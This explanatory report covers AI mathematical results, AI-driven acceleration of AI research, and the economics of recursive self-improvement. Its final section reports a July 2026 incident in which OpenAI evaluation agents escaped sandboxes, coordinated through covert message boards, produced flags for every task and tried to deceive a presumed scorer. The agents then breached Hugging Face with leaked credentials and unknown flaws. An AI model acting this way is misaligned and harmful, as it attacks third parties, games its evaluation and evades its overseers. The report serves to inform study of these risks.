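The uncounted problem concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this.

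Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These attempts were less systematic, so they do not count toward its official score of 3%. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
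| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, six successes in six attempts at a given problem would happen less than once in a million times. Astra could evidently solve problem 74 almost every time, while its chances on most others were much lower.

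The 172 failures do not show that the other problems are beyond the AI. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, three attempts would all fail 97% of the time. Making 300 attempts at $300 each would cost $90,000 per problem, which a large company could afford but is far more per problem than Epoch AI spent. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

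### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer in 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a shrinking vortex, whose speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

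OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of two of the four statements in the official problem, either of which would resolve it. The proof does not settle what happens without an outside force. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, found the proof in 88 hours. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. A single instance at Astra's ordinary speed of 54 tokens a second would have needed about 76 years to write all 130 billion. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

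The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so these were not 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's staff also gave different groups different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect useful ideas from each group and share them. This coordination probably helped more than repeating the attempt would have, but it makes it harder to tell how much the agents did unaided.

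GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI has published the Lean files, so anyone can check them. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result, which was still subject to further scrutiny.

OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was actually about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different problem about fluids. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort that overtakes the original project. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Few universities could afford to compete with a company that spends millions of dollars on a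 problem in less than a week.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs that others can check, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. There appears to be no public figure for the compute used to produce the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in this release. A better model could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve, but nobody can compare the two models fairly without knowing how much compute the release required.

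### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, predicts that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it and a more general version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released only Lean code, because the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long and unreadable. Alpöge had started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that his own summary of them might make no sense.

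The code had about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file and confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof, which one independent checker accepted in about three minutes and another in 28. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement.

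Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof by 99.6%, to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter thezvi. A checker makes such cuts safer because it will reject the shorter version if Claude removes something essential. At 40 lines a page, the shorter proof would still fill 1,900 pages, so mathematicians have a lot of work left to understand the argument.

International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not say which Claude version Alpöge had used. No figure for the compute appears to be public either, so although the proof is strong evidence of what AI can do, it is weak evidence of how much computing power AI needs to do it.

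Another claimed proof of the general version appeared around the same time. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, had worked on it for twelve years without AI. The proof had no Lean version, so it was too early to know whether it was correct.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Encryption also relies on answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. More chips alone will not break strong encryption. Even if Colossus 2 could test one key per operation, it would need about 3.6 billion years to try every 128-bit key. A mathematical discovery could be much more dangerous, because it might make most of that search unnecessary.

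A large quantum computer could break encryption that relies on prime factors, so governments want organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such machines. Two of the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research, done with Claude, that describes a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind both.

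iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an independent panel of cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. The panel recommended using their highest security levels. Anthropic also said that its results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It also issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies confirmed that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread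 threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the faster move. Their shared statement, in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*, does not mention AI.

The agencies say AI played a part in their warning, but they have not said which discoveries prompted it. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that they have not confirmed whether the warning concerns only Anthropic's published work. That work alone would be an odd reason for haste, because it targets the kind of mathematics behind the standards that the NSA wants people to adopt.

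The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack older encryption. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the lattice research had made the NSA generally more cautious. No public evidence supports either guess. The government was already trying to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption before Anthropic's papers appeared. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* notes that a White House order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

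A discovery could do harm long before then. Coin Insider reports the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so better encryption next year will not protect what they copy today. Some devices have security built into their hardware, and their owners may have to replace that hardware. If an AI can find a weakness in days and the repair takes years, institutions have to start the repair before they know exactly what the weakness is. The December statements are an example of such an early response, but they do not show that large amounts of compute caused the problem, because the agencies did not say how much compute the discoveries had required.

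### Fields without a quick checker

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Developers can therefore use a program that checks answers both to train a model and to pick out its best answers. Computer code and parts of AI research can also be tested quickly. But even in mathematics, no program can decide which questions are worth asking, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part.

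Written proofs without a Lean version also take a lot of expert work to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 experts reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, 300 attempts at one problem would need at least 600 reviews.

A cheaper but less reliable checker may accept many wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. About half the accepted answers will be wrong. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong ones, about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the proportion that are wrong stays the same. If the owner keeps only the answer with the highest score, extra attempts may make the result worse, because they give more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly scores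 highly.

In biology, how easily an answer can be checked depends on the question. A laboratory can quickly test whether thousands of molecules stick to a protein, but finding out whether a drug is safe may take years of trials on patients. More compute could produce better candidates and so reduce the number of trials, but it could not shorten each one. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would face a similar delay if their design needed testing.

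Military strategy is harder still because a war, unlike a chess game, cannot be repeated many times to find out which plan wins most often. Large computers can run many simulated wars instead, but these test a plan only against their designers' assumptions about the enemy. A search through millions of plans may find one that succeeds in the simulation because one of those assumptions is wrong.

In politics, people often disagree about what a good result would be, and a policy's effects are hard to separate from those of other events. But some political tasks can be tested quickly. A campaign can learn within hours which of a thousand messages brings in the most donations, though not whether its programme would make the country better off. Large amounts of compute may therefore improve political persuasion sooner than political judgement.

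## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of AI theory, modeled a similar process mathematically. In his model, society spends a fixed sum each year on machines that do research. Their discoveries make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more machine researchers the next year.

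Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. An exponentially growing quantity doubles at regular intervals, but here each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Nothing physical can grow infinitely, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth long before that point, though nobody knows when they would begin to matter.

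Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to help build better AI, which is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds, "We are not there yet".

### What the companies measure

Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, a later company study found that engineers submitted code changes five times as often as six months earlier. Anthropic warns in the study that more code is not necessarily better. The amount of code also does not measure other parts of research, such as deciding what to build and judging whether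 an experiment has worked.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads" the task, completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

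IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, which it drew from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so Claude was rating its own contribution. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a task counts only when it passes from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below that line in February, modest improvements could have moved them across it by August.

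Raj also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that many agents wait for human input for about 80% of their session time. The share of employees' AI sessions spent setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% to 22% in about half a year. The Decoder adds that checking code has become the bottleneck.

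OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that OpenAI wants to build a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting figure, readers can't tell whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, from 0.5% to 50%, or by some other hundredfold amount.

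The companies choose what to measure and what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more revealing measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as the development of new capabilities.

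### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

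In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

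METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the result depends heavily on how one analyses the test scores. Anthropic's own recent estimates, collected in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were somewhat lower.

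| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5× | thezvi |
| Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7× | thezvi |
| METR, from Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Infobae |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2× (plausibly 1.3–3) | Infobae |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4× | Lorica |

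METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's partly because it includes three newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate.

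Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the decision by writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also prevents independent researchers from testing the 80% estimate. METR warns that the index may overstate progress, because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

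Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later the company agreed, for a different reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress.

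Even a confirmed doubling would not prove that AI progress can keep accelerating without additional workers or chips. Anthropic tripled its workforce in a year, according to NDTV, and also used more chips.

### When self-improvement speeds up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate what this would require. Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a bakery makes 0.5% more bread with 1% more ovens, the elasticity is 0.5.

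The model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Two feedback loops connect today's efficiency with the rate at which researchers improve it:

1. In the self-feedback loop, past discoveries affect the search for new ones directly. They may supply useful tools, or they may use up the easy ideas. Call this elasticity *s*.
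2. In the core feedback loop, higher efficiency produces more capable AI, with elasticity *b*, and more capable AI speeds up discovery, with elasticity *c*. The strength of the whole loop is *b* × *c*.

The total elasticity is therefore

*E* = *s* + *b* × *c*.

With a fixed number of people and chips, progress accelerates only if *E* is greater than 1. When efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate stays the same if the amount researchers add each month also doubles. The growth rate rises if that amount more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles.

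Two invented cases show the difference. In both, *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | AI helps research a little | AI helps research a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of discovery to AI capability (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total elasticity (*E*) | 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
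| Third doubling | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 1.8 months |

AI helps to build better AI in both cases, but in the first it cannot make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the elasticities in the second case never changed, efficiency would become infinite after about 64 months. A machine that can design a better machine starts an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Good left out this condition, and even complete automation of research does not guarantee that it holds.

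In practice, elasticities change. Suppose an AI becomes excellent at making software use chips efficiently. If the software already runs at half the chips' potential speed, the AI can at most double that speed, and progress then slows again unless the AI can also improve something else. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They write the condition as a product:

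(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1.

For the return to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They take the last factor to be 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if one additional point raises research effort by at least

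1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points less. Evidence that AI helped engineers at that time was weak. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

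The fourfold gain is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and a faster engineer may still have to wait for an experiment. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months before. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points, so if these reports were accurate and the newer model was less than five points better, the gain per point would be above the threshold. METR considered the reports very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls.

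The threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. If efficiency grew only 2.5 times a year, another of the published estimates, the threshold would be about 18%. Their result therefore gives little assurance that AI research is below the threshold, but it identifies the figures companies would need to publish to settle the question.

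### Chips for experiments

An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and other development work, and 10% for the final training of its models. If an AI company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

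How much this matters depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a cook who runs out of one can use the other. Left and right shoes are complements, because more left shoes are useless without more right ones. Economists often describe cases in between with the formula

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*X*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *R* is research effort, *L* is the amount of thinking by people and AI, *X* is the computing power for experiments, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Suppose *L* and *X* both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the thinking by 100 while the experimental chips stay the same:

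| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times as much |

In the last row, research effort would never rise above twice its original level, even with a billion AI researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first calculation indicated that researchers and compute were substitutes. Their second accounted for experiments on frontier models needing more compute as the models grow, and it indicated that the two were complements. A company with ten times as many chips cannot run more full-size tests if each test also needs ten times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include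 Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic and consider it plausible that AI could accelerate its own development without additional chips. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, and researchers can try ideas on small models before training large ones. Past research in fields such as computer vision also gave high returns. But in those fields the number of researchers and the supply of compute grew together, so the record is weak evidence about what happens when only one grows.

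The disagreement depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough. Some algorithmic improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*, and efficiency beyond *T* is useless. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In that world an AI could discover brilliant algorithms and then have to wait years for the computers to use them. They add that researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they expected to have larger computers every year. With fixed hardware they might look for different ones.

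Companies can also use revenue from more capable AI to buy more chips, and the world's supply of chips is already growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This economic loop is slower than changing software, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can interrupt it, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

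METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's chip supply was growing throughout the period, so its experience shows that AI can speed up research while compute grows. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would matter most for Eth and Davidson's argument, which would increase the cognitive work going into research while keeping the chip supply fixed.

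### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He objects that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that growth eventually meets physical limits. He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance, for example in chess.

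Cunningham and colleagues' model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which lowers *s*. Researchers have found values of *s* well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The same is true of past software research, so acceleration would have to come from the core loop. Thorstad's objection therefore makes an explosion harder but does not rule it out. The chess argument is also incomplete, because steady gains in performance could still each raise research productivity by a constant percentage. The Epoch index rises by about the same number of points for each doubling of compute, so the effect on research depends on how much each point helps researchers.

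Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are more persuasive against endless growth than against a short burst. A tenfold improvement followed by a plateau would not be a singularity, but it could still be dangerous. Cotra suggests that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad doubts that such acceleration would compound. METR's data contain one clear increase in pace, which is not enough to show that a second will follow, or that it would come sooner.

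In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' own results to question whether any acceleration had begun. He read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat, whereas one would expect them to rise if AI were rapidly becoming a better researcher. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out.

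That reply is convincing for Anthropic but provides little evidence about OpenAI, whose internal data METR did not examine in the assessment. The lower figure of 1.4 for models from several companies also suggests that the whole industry may have accelerated less. However, some experts had expected less acceleration even at Anthropic. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

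### Less time to check new models

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up progress in every other field. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress first in work where success can be tested quickly, such as software and mathematics. A company could have much better programming agents within months while hospitals and factories changed little. This would limit the immediate economic effects, but an AI that is good mainly at programming could already help with attacks on computer networks.

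Faster research would also give companies less time to examine each model before they use it to build the next. If testing took three months, it would occupy a quarter of a one-year development cycle but all of a three-month cycle. Some regulatory proposals would require a waiting period before new models do research.

AI could speed up safety research too. Raj reports that during one week in July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the compute for research done by AI. Anthropic points out that safety work often needs fewer chips, so these shares do not measure all of the company's safety effort. But it is easier to check whether a model solves more programming problems than whether it would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested. AI may therefore improve capabilities faster than safety, even if a company gives both the same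 resources.

A faster pace would also increase the advantage of whoever is ahead. If two companies both progress twice as fast, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year's lead used to. The leader could gain even more by keeping its best models for its own research, as Anthropic did with the three models that METR examined. Governments and rivals would then have to judge the leader's abilities from older products.

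Anthropic already relies on AI to watch its research agents. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks all the agents' actions on the main platform before they are carried out. In August it blocked more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. If the number of agents grew tenfold and reviewers could read no more than they do now, people would read about one flagged transcript in 20,000.

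## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when about 700 of the agents running on them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The attack tests the argument's fourth premise, that a very capable AI may act against the interests of society.

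The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its authors work at METR, and the third represented Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, agreed the questions with them, and removed some confidential details from their report.

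### The evaluation

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves that its attack worked. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

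About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw is useless to an attacker in 30–40% of the programs, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to keep working for days.

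### Early warnings

Agents had escaped their isolation before. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in a shared software store to ask other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the same store to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs of both in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but saw no need to stop it. A week later, the agents sent the service so much traffic that it crashed. OpenAI investigated, repaired the weakness it found and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. The people in charge did not understand how important those messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or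 failed to act on several warnings.

### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

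Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had found each flag. They spent the following days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI's version of ExploitGym made no such check.

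Some agents broke into Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the scoring worked. They used leaked passwords and previously unknown security flaws.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent posts the first message on the main board. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and shares them. |
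| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses confidential data to an agent. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents suddenly stop running. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. |
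| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend.

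The agents that stopped on 12 July included all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know which one. The attack was therefore much weaker by the time Hugging Face stopped it, and nobody knows how far it would otherwise have gone.

Hugging Face did not know whose AI had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by the time it announced the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

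Hugging Face ended the attack about two days after its server first leaked confidential data. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after that leak, and a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered it. Without that intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent became a manager and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents took over particular problems, looked after shared tools or recruited volunteers for risky experiments. During the attack, they specialised in different parts of Hugging Face's network.

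Discoveries spread quickly because agents tested one another's results and posted instructions. On 11 July, Hugging Face's own credentials were on the board 26 minutes after the first server disclosed confidential data. Another agent repeated the method, and the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

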